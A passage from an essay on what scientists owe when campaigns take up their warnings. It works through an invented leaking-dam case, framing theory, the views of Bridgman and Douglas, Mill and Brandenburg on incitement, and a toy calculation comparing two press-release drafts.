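# Scientists' Responsibility for Movements That Act on Their Warnings

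## How a scientific warning becomes a campaign

Scientists who discover a danger often warn the public, and campaigners often take up the warning. The campaigners may then add a remedy, a deadline or a form of protest that the scientists never proposed and would reject. Nuclear physicists, molecular biologists and climate scientists have all faced this problem, and AI researchers face it now. Philosophers, lawyers and the scientists themselves disagree about what the scientists then owe, and to whom.

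An invented case avoids the politics of a real one. Engineers inspect an old dam above a town and find water seeping under its foundation. They publish a statement saying that the dam may fail in a severe flood, and they put the chance of this at one in fifty over the next ten years. They make no recommendation because they have not yet compared the options. Within a month, a campaign forms. Its members hand out leaflets with the engineers' names on them, tell the town that the dam will burst by spring, and demand the demolition of every dam in the country. Some chain themselves to the gates. One night, a man whom nobody in the campaign knows sets fire to the dam owner's offices, and a guard is seriously burned.

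The engineers wrote about one dam, one kind of flood and one probability, and other people added everything else in the campaign. But without the engineers' statement, the leaflets would have had no authority, and there might have been no campaign. The statement was a warning, which here means a public statement by researchers that something may cause serious harm. The activist reading is what a campaign takes the warning to imply, including any remedy, deadline or tactic that the campaigners add.

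### Diagnosis, remedy and call to act

In sociologists' terms, the campaigners framed the engineers' statement. A frame, a concept sociologists took mainly from Erving Goffman's 1974 work, is an interpretation through which people recognise and label events. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews some fifteen years of research on how activists build interpretations that will win them supporters, and sorts the activists' work into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, activists identify a problem and say who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing, they propose a solution and a plan for reaching it. In motivational framing, they give people reasons to join in. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) reduces the first two tasks to three questions: what is the problem, who or what is to blame, and what should be done?

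Put to the dam, the scheme separates the two contributions.

| Part of the message | What the engineers supplied | What the campaign added |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: the problem | Seepage under one dam; a one-in-fifty chance of failure in ten years | All dams are dangerous, and this one will burst by spring |
| Diagnosis: the blame | A physical cause | Owners who put profit before safety |
| Remedy | Nothing | Demolition of every dam |
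| Call to act | Nothing | Your family sleeps below that wall, so come to the gates |

The engineers did not even complete the diagnosis. People who agree about a problem can disagree bitterly about what to blame, as Benford found when he studied the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s. Its groups feared the same weapons but variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, and one or both of the superpowers.

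Scientists usually describe only the problem and its physical cause because their evidence covers nothing more. Choosing whether to repair a leaking dam, drain it or move the town requires weighing money, livelihoods and fairness, which seepage measurements cannot settle. Evensen (2019) made the same point about the school strikers who urged politicians to listen to the science, arguing in *The rhetorical limitations of the #FridaysForFuture movement* that listening is at most a starting point for the ethical and political questions.

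Readers do not stop there, however. In *Accommodating Science*, Fahnestock (1986) explained why using stasis theory, a tool from ancient rhetoric that orders the questions people dispute in a court case: whether something happened, what its nature or cause was, whether it was good or bad, and what anyone should do about it. Scientists writing a research paper argue mostly about whether an effect is real. Members of the public take that as settled and move on to the other questions, and Fahnestock thought they would do so even if a journalist reported the paper with almost no distortion. She added that people in the West, and Americans above all, tend to presume that a situation they judge bad demands reform. Her evidence was a set of paired articles that she picked herself, so she could illustrate the pattern but not measure how common it is. Most of her examples also concerned curiosities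 such as carrion-eating bees, and a danger to readers' own town should lead them to ask what to do about it sooner. If Fahnestock is right, scientists who say nothing about the remedy leave other people to propose one.

A warning can influence the choice of remedy even if it doesn't propose one. Benford and Snow regard the matter as open, but cite research suggesting that the causes people name narrow the range of solutions that seem reasonable to them. For example, engineers who blame a dam's condition on ageing concrete draw attention to every old dam in the country, while those who blame it on ten missed inspections draw attention to the dam's owner.

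The campaigners have good reason to keep the engineers' names on the leaflet. Audiences find speakers with status and expertise more persuasive, and the peace groups that Benford studied put former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg on their platforms for this reason. But the engineers' expertise covers only the seepage, and a reader of the leaflet can easily suppose that it covers the demolition too.

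### How a reading departs from the warning

Campaigners can depart from a warning in five ways, and one leaflet may combine several of them.

People who repeat a warning can raise its certainty or its scale, so that "may fail" becomes "will fail" and one dam becomes all dams. Fahnestock traced this kind of change in press coverage of a 1980 paper in *Science* by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley on sex differences in mathematics scores. They wrote that they favoured one hypothesis but that their data fitted numerous others. *Newsweek* printed the hypothesis as their conclusion, without the hedge. It also reported a striking result from a group of eighth-graders that the researchers had left out of their own comparison of extremes because the group had only 22 members. Critics answered the paper in *Science* a few weeks later, but the popular press did not report their objections.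 Scientists sometimes exaggerate their own findings. Fahnestock found that one paper's lead author told a magazine that hibernating bears in effect digest their own waste, a claim that appears nowhere in the paper.

Campaigners can bring a warning's deadline closer, so that "over the next ten years" becomes "by spring". Disarmament activists gave Benford four kinds of reason for joining in: the severity of the threat, its urgency, the chance that action would work, and duty. The more the activists stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could succeed, and they kept going by talking about duty instead. A deadline that brings people to a protest may therefore also persuade them that protest is hopeless.

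Campaigners can propose a different remedy. They may call for demolition where the engineers, after comparing the options, might have chosen a new drainage system. Scientists may face several remedies at once, because groups within one movement differ chiefly over the remedy. Benford and Snow give the example of the American movement against the death penalty, in which one wing works to abolish the punishment and another to save its clients one at a time.

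Campaigners can pick a target other than the subject of the warning. The engineers wrote about a structure, but the campaigners are angry at a company. The target may not even match what the campaigners think caused the problem. In one survey, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

Finally, campaigners can turn to unlawful or violent tactics, even when they represent the warning accurately. They could copy the engineers' statement word for word, ask for exactly the repair the engineers would choose, and still blockade the road.

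An interpretation can add to a scientific warning without distorting it. Somebody has to propose a remedy, and citizens are entitled to do so. Climate Matters' *Telling the Truth, Uniting Behind the Science* examines how Extinction Rebellion, Fridays for Future and similar groups use the reports of the UN's climate panel, and judges the result an effective form of science communication. Such additions become a problem when the public cannot tell which parts came from the scientists.

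### Movement, lawbreaking wing and lone attacker

The people at the dam also acted in very different ways. Most of the movement stayed within the law, printing leaflets, holding meetings and writing to the newspaper. The members who chained themselves to the gates broke the law openly, and philosophers would mostly call this civil disobedience. The usual definition, from John Rawls, is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* places it between legal protest on one side and militant protest or forcible resistance on the other.

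Scholars disagree about where non-violence ends. Many, like the authorities and much of the public, count any damage to property as violence. Some accept minor damage as non-violent if it clearly relates to the protesters' message, and others put property damage in a category of its own. So if a few members had cut through the fence and smashed a control panel, reasonable people would have disagreed about whether the campaign was still non-violent. Scientists who say they support peaceful protest but oppose violence do not make clear whether they oppose such damage.

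The arsonist belongs to neither group. He acted in secret, he hurt someone, and no organisation chose or planned what he did. He may have read the leaflet, the engineers' original statement, or neither. The dam's owner would still benefit from describing the letter-writers, the people at the gates and the arsonist as one movement. Benford and Snow use the term "counterframing" for such attempts by opponents to undermine a movement's message.

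### Causing a harm and deserving blame for it

Suppose the guard's family asks who is responsible for the burns. A person is causally responsible for a harm if they helped bring it about. Judges in English-speaking countries usually decide this by asking whether the harm would have happened without that person's act. This is called the but-for test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats it as the dominant definition of factual cause. The people who built the dam count as causes under this test, and so do the engineers if the arsonist learned of the danger from them.

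Moral responsibility, meaning that someone deserves praise or blame, takes more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. The engineers' case is less simple, because they had some reason to expect alarm, perhaps less to expect a campaign against every dam in the country, and very little to expect a fire.

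The arsonist's own free decision also came between the engineers' statement and the guard's burns, which makes him an intervening agent. In Anglo-American law, such a person can release the earlier one from liability if he acts later, voluntarily and without coercion, is old enough and sane enough to answer for himself, and intends the harm or is at least reckless about it. The arsonist seems to meet all of these conditions. He must also act independently of any motive that the earlier person supplied, which is harder to judge. The engineers gave him a true belief, that the dam endangers the town, but did not urge him to do anything. If a true belief counts as a motive, almost no warner can use the intervening agent as a defence, but if only encouragement counts, almost every warner can. The legal rules are only an analogy, because courts use them mainly to decide how far a culpable person's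 liability extends, and it is not an offence to publish a sound inspection result.

People also use "responsibility" to mean an obligation, as when they say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. Someone can have an obligation to deal with a problem without being to blame for it. A passer-by who did not start a fire may still have to call the fire brigade, and engineers who deserve no blame for a misleading leaflet may still have to correct it.

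The obvious way to correct it is a disavowal, a public statement by the people who gave the warning that they do not endorse a reading of their warning, a group or an act. The engineers can issue one kind without the others. They can easily condemn the arson, since nobody expects them to approve of it. If they declare that they have no connection with the campaign, they lose some goodwill among people who took their warning seriously. Rejecting the reading is the hardest to word, because the dam really is unsafe. If they announce that the dam will probably not burst by spring, the owner can quote them as a reason to do nothing.

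### Four questions and four views

In any real case it helps to ask four questions, in this order:

1. What did the warners say?
2. What did campaigners add?
3. How did the warners respond?
4. What followed?

An account of what the warners said has to include their interviews as well as their papers, as Fahnestock's bear researcher illustrates. Unless that account is exact, nobody can tell what the campaigners added. Judging what followed needs the most caution, because a campaign that fades after a disavowal may have faded for other reasons, such as a dry winter.

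The answers matter because people who think about such cases hold four different views of what warners owe. On the narrowest view, scientists answer only for the accuracy of what they say, and the engineers owed the town correct figures and nothing else. This view has a long history. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré assigned ethics and science to separate domains in 1905, in a remark that opens *Fear Mongering & Fact Mongering* in Issues in Science and Technology. On the second view, scientists also answer for the readings they could have foreseen, so the engineers were reckless or negligent if they could have expected the panic and took no care to prevent it. The third view is more demanding. It holds that people who understand a danger should campaign against it themselves, so the engineers should have worked out a repair and fought for it in public. On the fourth view, scientists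 should tone down alarming warnings or keep them among specialists, so the engineers should have taken their one-in-fifty estimate to the owner and the regulator, and not to the town.

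## The view that scientists answer only for accuracy

On the narrowest of the four views, the dam engineers owed the town only true, properly qualified claims. They had to get the one-in-fifty figure right, state that it applied to severe floods and a ten-year period, admit what they had not inspected, and keep to the same claims when a reporter called. Fahnestock's bear researcher, who told a magazine something that was not in the paper, would have failed this standard. Engineers who meet it owe nothing more, because the townspeople are free adults who now know what the engineers know. Those who print leaflets or chain themselves to a gate are responsible for that choice themselves.

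### Bridgman's case for the free scientist

After Hiroshima, many physicists felt that they should answer for the uses of their discoveries. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize, disagreed. *Time* quoted him in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

In a 1947 essay, *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, Bridgman separated moral responsibility from merely causal responsibility and denied that scientists are morally obliged to make sure society uses their discoveries well. Jalloh (2024) explains his reasoning in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*. If scientists have such a duty, then society has a right to demand that they perform it and to punish them if they don't. Bridgman denied that right because he thought that only individuals exist, and that in a free society they may not claim their neighbours' labour.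 He left control of discoveries to politicians and policymakers, who can already choose which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

He also argued that research needs freedom, because people who try to understand nature "can dare to accept no handicaps". The philosopher Heather Douglas takes him to mean that knowledge is valuable enough to excuse scientists from other moral claims. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), she replies that their role does not exempt them from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent.

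Bridgman took part in public affairs himself. He measured how uranium behaves under extreme pressure for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and in 1955 he signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, an appeal for peace in the face of the hydrogen bomb. Jalloh finds this consistent, because Bridgman objected to responsibilities that others impose on scientists, not to those they take up freely. By Bridgman's reasoning, the engineers may join the campaign or denounce it, but nobody may require them to do either.

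Part of this argument does not apply to warnings. Bridgman was defending inquiry, and scientists issue public warnings after they have inquired. Jalloh compares his scientist to a chess player, who may make a weak move to teach an opponent. Teaching is a good reason for the move, but it is not a chess reason. Engineers who address a town are closer to the player who is teaching than to one playing to win, so they cannot claim the freedom that Bridgman wanted for research.

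Bridgman's objection to conscription does apply to the engineers. If they had to make sure that everybody used their finding well, a few days of inspection could commit them to years of policing leaflets, and the number of years would depend on strangers. But Bridgman gives the engineers little reason to be accurate with the town. According to Jalloh, he thought that scientists must always be honest with themselves but could decide on practical grounds whether to be honest with other people. Defenders of the accuracy view need some other basis for the duty to be accurate with the public.

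### Policy as the citizens' decision

They can find one in the value-free ideal, the principle that scientists should not use moral or political values to justify their findings. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, derives it from democracy and personal autonomy. Citizens and their representatives should set a society's goals, and if experts mix their own preferences into the findings, a few people end up setting those goals instead. The same applies to private decisions. A family deciding whether to sell a house below the dam needs to know the chance of a flood, and if the engineers have adjusted their estimate to suit their own idea of a good outcome, they have made part of the family's decision. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, finds that the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois also based the ideal on the place of science in a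 democracy.

The ideal rules out well-meant adjustments in both directions. Engineers who round the figure up to get the dam repaired, or down to prevent a panic, take the decision away from the town. This is the strongest point I know of in the view's favour, because asking scientists to manage the public's reaction gives them a motive to distort the facts.

The mathematician Jacob Bronowski made the democratic argument in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), pointing out that British voters elect 630 members of Parliament, not scientists, to make policy. His model was Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and left the decision to the President. He contrasted Einstein with Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Bronowski argued that Fuchs decided for himself what to do with an invention,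 and that people who say scientists should never have invented or disclosed something are asking them to do the same.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, complained in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948) that some scientists use talk of responsibility to justify intruding into fields where they have no experience or knowledge. He thought their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science and to communicating the truths they found.

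Bronowski supports the accuracy view only on who decides. He also wanted scientists to refuse work that offended their consciences and to spend most of their time explaining science to voters, so he would have expected engineers to do more than publish one correct statement.

Critics of the value-free ideal say that scientists cannot live up to it. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Engineers who announce that a dam is unsafe have in effect judged that a false alarm would be better than a missed danger, and that judgement is partly moral. Betz accepts much of this for plain statements but answers that scientists can hedge. They can report a range, run several models, call an outcome possible or unlikely, or say what follows if the reader accepts a certain rate of error. He cites the UN climate panel as an example. *To Hedge or Not to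 Hedge* gives another reason to hedge, since an unhedged claim may depend on standards that much of the public does not share.

Douglas objects that scientists make a moral judgement when they leave out an uncertainty because it is too small to matter. Defenders can reply that scientists may keep adding hedges until the remaining doubt is no greater than the doubt people accept about everyday facts. This reply seems right in principle, but each hedge makes a warning longer and is one more detail that readers can leave out. The engineers' one-in-fifty claim was already hedged, and the campaign dropped the hedge within a month.

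### Listeners who decide for themselves

Defenders also argue that the campaigners are intervening agents, because those who wrote the leaflets decided as freely as the arsonist did.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the freedom to publish provocative opinions in the press, such as the claim that corn-dealers (grain merchants) are "starvers of the poor". But he thought the authorities could justly punish someone who delivered this opinion to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or who handed it round the same mob on a placard.

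American law protects speakers further. The controlling precedent on illegal advocacy is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said that if the government went on suppressing white people, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless their advocacy aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

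The engineers were well within this limit. They urged nobody to break the law, described a risk spread over ten years, and were not addressing a crowd. If the Constitution protects a man who hinted at racial revenge, it surely protects people who reported a leak. One of the justices also quoted an older dissent by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "every idea is an incitement" and that only the speaker's enthusiasm for the result separates an opinion from an incitement in the narrower sense. The engineers were not inciting anyone in that sense, because they had no enthusiasm for a fire.

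Mill's example is also a problem for the accuracy view. The words about corn-dealers are the same in the newspaper and on the placard, so the speaker's guilt must depend on the setting. Mill did not make it depend on whether the opinion was false. A speaker with perfect evidence against the corn-dealer would presumably still be wrong to present it to the mob. Likewise, the engineers should not read their findings aloud to an angry crowd outside the owner's offices, even if every figure is correct.

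Defenders can accept this exception and keep it narrow. Mill was describing speech that amounts to instigation because the hearers are about to act and have no time to think. Someone who publishes the same opinion in a newspaper gives readers time to check it, argue about it or ignore it. If a stranger later copies it onto a placard and shows it to a mob, the stranger has chosen that audience. The accuracy view must then be amended to say that accuracy is enough only when the audience has a chance to deliberate, but most scientific warnings give their audience that chance.

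A more serious problem is that both Mill and the Court were discussing punishment. The Klan leader went free, but few people would conclude that he had done nothing wrong. At the end of the preceding chapter, Mill himself said that the law should not restrain abusive or unfair argument, but that the public should condemn anyone who argues with malice, bigotry or a lack of candour. So the incitement cases show that a state should not jail the engineers, but they do not settle whether the guard's family may blame them.

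Defenders can still draw some support from Mill. The faults he wanted the public to condemn all lie in how people argue, and being followed by the wrong people is not among them. He praised those who describe their opponents honestly, "exaggerating nothing to their discredit" and holding back nothing in their favour. That is close to an accuracy standard, although it is wider than getting the figures right. Engineers would fail it if they exaggerated the owner's neglect, but not if their careful report attracted an arsonist.

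### The warnings that nobody would give

Defenders also argue that if warners had to answer for every misuse of a warning, many would keep quiet. An engineer who reports a leaking dam would risk blame for whatever strangers do next, while the whole town would benefit from the repair. Staying silent would carry much less risk, because after a flood few people ask which experts had suspected a leak. Experts would be most reluctant to give frightening warnings, which are the most likely to attract extreme followers but are often the ones a town most needs to hear.

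Mill saw something similar in public debate. He wrote that abuse from the side of the prevailing opinion deters people from professing contrary opinions, and that people with unpopular views get a hearing only if they speak with great moderation. He did not measure this effect, and he was writing about insults, not blame for other people's crimes. It is plausible that such blame silences scientists in a similar way, but that is an inference from his observation.

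Fear of blame can also push experts to speak. In March 1946, Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the nuclear tests planned at Bikini Atoll. Some people feared that the bomb might make the ocean explode. Bridgman worried that even if nothing happened, the public might later learn that the argument against an explosion had been weak and that scientists had allowed the gamble. He thought the public's reaction could destroy scientific freedom.

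So the argument from silence is a strong objection to holding warners responsible for every misuse of their warnings, but a weaker objection to blaming them for carelessness. Engineers can already face legal claims over careless inspections, and they still inspect dams.

### True statements that mislead

Accuracy does not determine which true things scientists should say. The engineers could have announced that the dam has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years. This is the same estimate as a one-in-fifty chance of failure, but the owner would have been happy to publicize it.

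In Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Adam Briggle described testimony that the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2017. Pielke said there was little evidence that climate change had made weather more extreme. Briggle found no factual error in this claim. But the UN report that Pielke relied on also stated, in bold at the top, that climate warming was unequivocal. When Pielke ended by mentioning a modest carbon tax, the committee laughed, and one member called it "blasphemy". In Briggle's account, the members had heard good news and did not want to hear anything else.

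A defender can answer that accuracy applies to a statement as a whole. Engineers who print only the 98 per cent have left out something that would change a reader's mind, so they should print both figures. This answer works well for a single number, but less well when hundreds of facts are relevant and a press release has room for six. Betz's ideal doesn't help, because it governs how scientists justify their findings, not which ones they announce.

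Hilligardt and Wilholt suggest a way to choose in *Science and democracy*. They argue that science supplies the information that democratic decisions require, and from this they derive both its independence and its need to respond to citizens' values and preferences. The engineers could therefore ask what the people below the dam would want to know, and begin with that. This is a good answer, but it requires the engineers to think about their audience, which the accuracy view seemed to make unnecessary.

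Even scientists who answer only for accuracy would have to think about how the public will understand them, because people can predictably misread an accurate sentence. Bronowski complained about the phrase "cobalt bomb", which was a technical term for medical equipment until newspapers began using it for a kind of hydrogen bomb. He said nearly everyone in Britain had heard the phrase, but hardly anyone could tell the treatment from the weapon. A hospital that truthfully announced it had bought a cobalt bomb would have terrified its neighbours.

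Defenders of this view have two replies. The first is that clear wording is part of accuracy, so the hospital should have said "a machine for treating cancer". The second is that careless and hostile readers must not decide what scientists may say. Somebody will misread almost any warning, and if a predictable misreading were enough to condemn a warning, the dam's owner could silence the engineers by misreading theirs on purpose.

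The second reply is convincing when the engineers could prevent a misreading only by withholding or weakening the warning, but much less so when one more true sentence would have prevented it. The engineers knew that they had not compared repair with demolition. If they had added a line saying so, the campaign would have found it harder to attach the engineers' names to a demand to demolish every dam in the country.

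## The view that scientists answer for foreseeable readings

Many people hold that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable readings of a warning as well as for its accuracy. If the engineers could have kept their names off a demolition leaflet by adding one more true sentence, these people would call it careless to leave that sentence out. Much of the argument for this view comes from Heather Douglas's paper replying to Bridgman.

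### Douglas's argument from ordinary duties

Douglas distinguishes general moral responsibilities, which bind everyone, from role responsibilities, which come with a position such as parent, lawyer or scientist. A role usually adds duties without removing any, so new parents take on duties to their children and keep those they have to everyone else. A few roles do remove duties. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime does not have to report it, although Douglas thinks the rest of us would. The exemption makes sense only because others in the justice system are responsible for uncovering the crime.

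The general duties that matter here concern unintended harms. Douglas takes her definitions of recklessness and negligence from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote in 1970 that people are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk to themselves or others. They are negligent when they create such a risk unknowingly but through their own fault, for example by weighing the risk too hastily, ignoring its size, judging it badly or never thinking about it.

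Douglas gives the example of a landowner who sets fire to a field in a dry summer. A landowner who never thought about how to control the fire is negligent if it spreads to the neighbours' land, and one who knew that it might spread and did not care is reckless. Both must answer for the damage, although they only wanted to clear the brush. But some known risks are reasonable. Douglas accepts that a driver may speed through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not for fun.

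She then gives two reasons for thinking that the scientist's role does not remove these duties in the way that the lawyer's role removes the duty to report. First, people do not value truth above everything else. Controlled tests on human beings may be the only way to learn fully what a chemical does to the body, yet no parent would hand over a child for them. Second, outsiders can regulate a technology but have far less control over the effects of knowledge once people have it. Scientists have some control because they choose what to study and how to present it.

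The last step in the argument is that scientists could give up their general duties only if somebody else took them over. Ethics boards already do part of this work for experiments on people, but they review a project at one stage, and risky choices can come up at any stage. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for example, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that it could not. Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have done this. Overseers who could do it would need to follow the research from day to day and have the power to change it, so the scientists would lose their autonomy.

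This is a good argument against scientists who want both freedom and exemption from responsibility. It has less force against those who would accept close supervision, as Douglas (2011) recognised in *The Dark Side of Science*: "The more oversight scientists submit to, the less responsibility they bear".

### From research to warnings

Douglas wrote mainly about which research projects to pursue, which methods to use and what happens if a result is wrong. She mentioned wording twice, writing that scientists can influence the effects of their findings by "framing the presentation of the results, emphasizing some implications over others", and that a responsible scientist may need more time to decide how to present them. She did not discuss campaigns that take up a warning, so applying her argument to the dam engineers extends it.

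In some ways the argument fits warnings better than research, because Bridgman's plea for free inquiry does not cover warnings. A general duty covers everything a person does, including publishing a warning, as the engineers did. The point about autonomy also applies, because if engineers refuse to think about how the public will read their warnings, their employer's press office will do it for them and may remove the one-in-fifty figure.

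The comparison with the brush fire is looser because a warning, unlike a fire, spreads through people who decide what to make of it. The landowner could also have left the brush alone with little harm, whereas engineers who say nothing about a leaking dam leave the town below it in danger. So the extension is most plausible as a duty about how to word a warning, not about whether to give one.

On that reading, the engineers were reckless if they drafted a sentence saying that they had not compared repair with demolition, realized that without it campaigners would claim their support, and cut it to get a better headline. They were negligent if they did not realize this but should have. They were neither if they printed the sentence and the campaign ignored it.

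In her 2011 article, Douglas held scientists responsible for unintended effects only if these are "readily foreseeable in specific detail". Einstein was not responsible for the atomic bomb merely because its designers could use his equation, but the scientists who built it were. She set a lower bar in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, where she called it negligent not to think about "plausible" unintended effects. The two standards are compatible if scientists must think about whatever is plausible but answer only for what such thinking would have made clear. The engineers should then have considered the possibility of violence. With an hour's thought they might well have predicted the leaflet, but they could not have foreseen which man would act, on which night or at which offices.

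Courts decide what somebody should have foreseen by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of one another's work. They also know how to write for effect, since they write their papers to persuade readers that the research matters. Engineers who can word a grant application to impress a funder should have some idea how journalists will read a press release.

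Scientific professions seldom require their members to answer for foreseeable readings of their work. *Trust and professionalism in science* compares codes of conduct for scientists and physicians. All nine medical codes in its sample forbid negligence, but only four of the ten scientific codes do, and none of those four explains what scientists must do to avoid it.

### A duty to correct other people's mistakes

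Recklessness and negligence concern what scientists do before they publish. In *Speak No Evil*, Evans (2010) adds a duty that continues afterwards. He argues that scientists must do their best to prevent or mitigate misrepresentation of their work, whether a journalist or politician misrepresents it by accident or on purpose. He gives three arguments for this duty and thinks each is sufficient on its own.

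The first is about vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another, in Evans's sense, when the other's choices greatly affect the first person's interests, and this dependence obliges the other to help. Even if a newspaper invented the spring deadline, the townspeople depend on the engineers to check it.

Evans bases his second argument on professional status. He imagines a man who has a medical degree but has never practised, and who sees a stranger's eyelid droop and one side of the stranger's face go rigid. Because the man recognises a stroke, he has a greater responsibility to call for help than other pedestrians do. Scientists, likewise, are sometimes the only people who can tell that a claim misuses their findings. The public has also paid for much of their training, which gives it a claim on their skills.

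The third argument appeals to self-interest, since a field can lose credibility and funding when its science is misrepresented. Evans concedes that exaggeration has helped some fields, such as nanotechnology, but argues that its long-term effects are far less certain than the short-term gains. The self-interest argument is the weakest of the three when applied to warnings, because a frightening misreading could keep a dam-safety institute funded for years and so give its staff a selfish reason to leave the mistake uncorrected.

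Evans uses "responsibility" only to mean an obligation and leaves blame for another discussion. But he later says that scientists who do nothing are "partly at fault" for the resulting harm. The two claims are consistent if the fault lies in failing to correct the error rather than in causing it.

He also admits that the duty could be too demanding, since a scientist who tried to find and answer every misuse would soon be exhausted. He falls back on a narrower duty, under which scientists are culpable if they let stand a misrepresentation that they come across and are equipped to correct. He would leave organised campaigns of distortion mostly to professional societies. The narrower duty seems reasonable for the engineers. They should answer a leaflet that a worried resident brings to their office, but they need not search the town for others.

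However, the duty covers only misrepresentation. "The dam will burst by spring" misrepresents the engineers' finding. "Demolish every dam" is a political demand, and it misrepresents the engineers only if the leaflet implies that they support it. Under Evans's argument, they have a duty to correct that implication, but not to argue against the demand.

A correction may also be too narrow to help. In the late 1970s the National Front, a British neo-fascist party, cited the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen in pamphlets claiming that races are born with different intelligence. Carlson's *Spread This Like Wildfire!* (2022) recounts that in 1978 the biologist Steven Rose called on both men in *Nature* to dissociate themselves from the party, and both did. Eysenck added that nobody familiar with his or Jensen's writings could possibly read the party's policies into them. That may have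 been true, but most people who received the pamphlets were not familiar with those writings. By 1980 the party's publications were citing other biologists, including John Maynard Smith and Richard Dawkins, who then had to write letters of their own. Carlson considers all these replies toothless. After 1978, a scientist working on genes and behaviour could no longer call this use of the work unforeseeable.

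### When nobody in the field saw it coming

Douglas judges what each scientist should have foreseen by what colleagues were discussing. Lefevere and Schliesser (2015), in *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices*, raise three objections. Scientists in a field do not always talk to one another, because some do secret or commercial work and nobody can read everything. Scientists also help set the standard by which others will judge them, so if no journal discusses a risk, every member can claim it was unforeseeable. And Douglas overlooks the character of the field, which may be closed-minded or overconfident even though each member behaves normally.

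Lefevere and Schliesser's main example is the Dutch Central Planning agency, which produces economic forecasts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agency studied its own failure to consider how a collapse like that of the bank Lehman Brothers would affect the economy, and it repeatedly pointed out that all the other forecasters had failed too. Lefevere and Schliesser call this "The-Everybody-Did-It" syndrome and treat it as evidence of collective negligence. They argue that a scientific community can be to blame for consequences that none of its members foresaw, if it paid too little attention to people with other approaches who might have foreseen them. In *Collective culpable ignorance*, the philosopher de Haan similarly argues about groups in general that it can be unfair to expect any one member to have known something, yet fair to expect it of the members together.

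Suppose dam engineers have never discussed how towns read inspection reports. By Douglas's test, each of them is blameless. Lefevere and Schliesser would ask whether the profession had ever listened to anyone who might know, such as reporters, local officials or sociologists. They expect only ordinary open-mindedness from most individual scientists, but say those who advise on policy must seek out approaches other than their own. They also suggest that governments spend 10 to 25 per cent of a research budget on criticism, replication and alternatives to the dominant approach.

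I find this criticism convincing, but it is mostly about how a profession should reform, and the engineers still have to write a press release this week.

### An invented calculation

Scientists who foresee a bad reading still have to decide how to word the release, because the wording that prevents that reading may also lose useful readers. A calculation using only invented numbers shows how the two effects compare.

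The engineers have two drafts. The short one gives the danger and the one-in-fifty figure. The longer one adds that the engineers have not compared repair with demolition, and that the dam is very unlikely to fail by spring. Four things matter:

- **Readers reached.** The short draft reaches 100,000 people. The longer one reaches 90,000, because some editors find it dull.
- **Change in the chance of a harmful act.** The short draft raises each reader's chance of committing a serious arson by one in a million, and the longer one by one in two million.
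- **Size of the harm.** Each attack does £2 million of damage, counting injuries.
- **Useful attention lost.** A dam failure would cost £100 million, so a one-in-fifty chance of failure amounts to an expected loss of £2 million. If 100,000 informed readers raise the chance of a timely repair by 25 percentage points, their attention is worth £500,000, or £5 each.

The short draft leads to 0.1 expected attacks (100,000 × 1/1,000,000) and the longer one to 0.045 (90,000 × 1/2,000,000). The longer draft therefore prevents 0.055 expected attacks, worth £110,000, but loses 10,000 readers, worth £50,000. The engineers should publish the longer draft.

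In general, call the number of readers *N*, the added chance of a harmful act per reader *p*, the harm per act *H* and the value of one reader's attention *v*, with 1 for the short draft and 2 for the longer one. The longer draft is better when

*H* × (*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₂*p*₂) > *v* × (*N*₁ − *N*₂)

The answer changes easily if one input changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Harm prevented by the longer draft | Attention lost | Better draft |
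|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £110,000 | £50,000 | Longer |
| The longer draft loses 30,000 readers, not 10,000 | £130,000 | £150,000 | Short |
| The longer draft cuts the added chance of arson by a tenth, not by half | £38,000 | £50,000 | Short |
| A dam failure would cost £1 billion, not £100 million | £110,000 | £500,000 | Short |
| The longer draft loses no readers | £100,000 | £0 | Longer |

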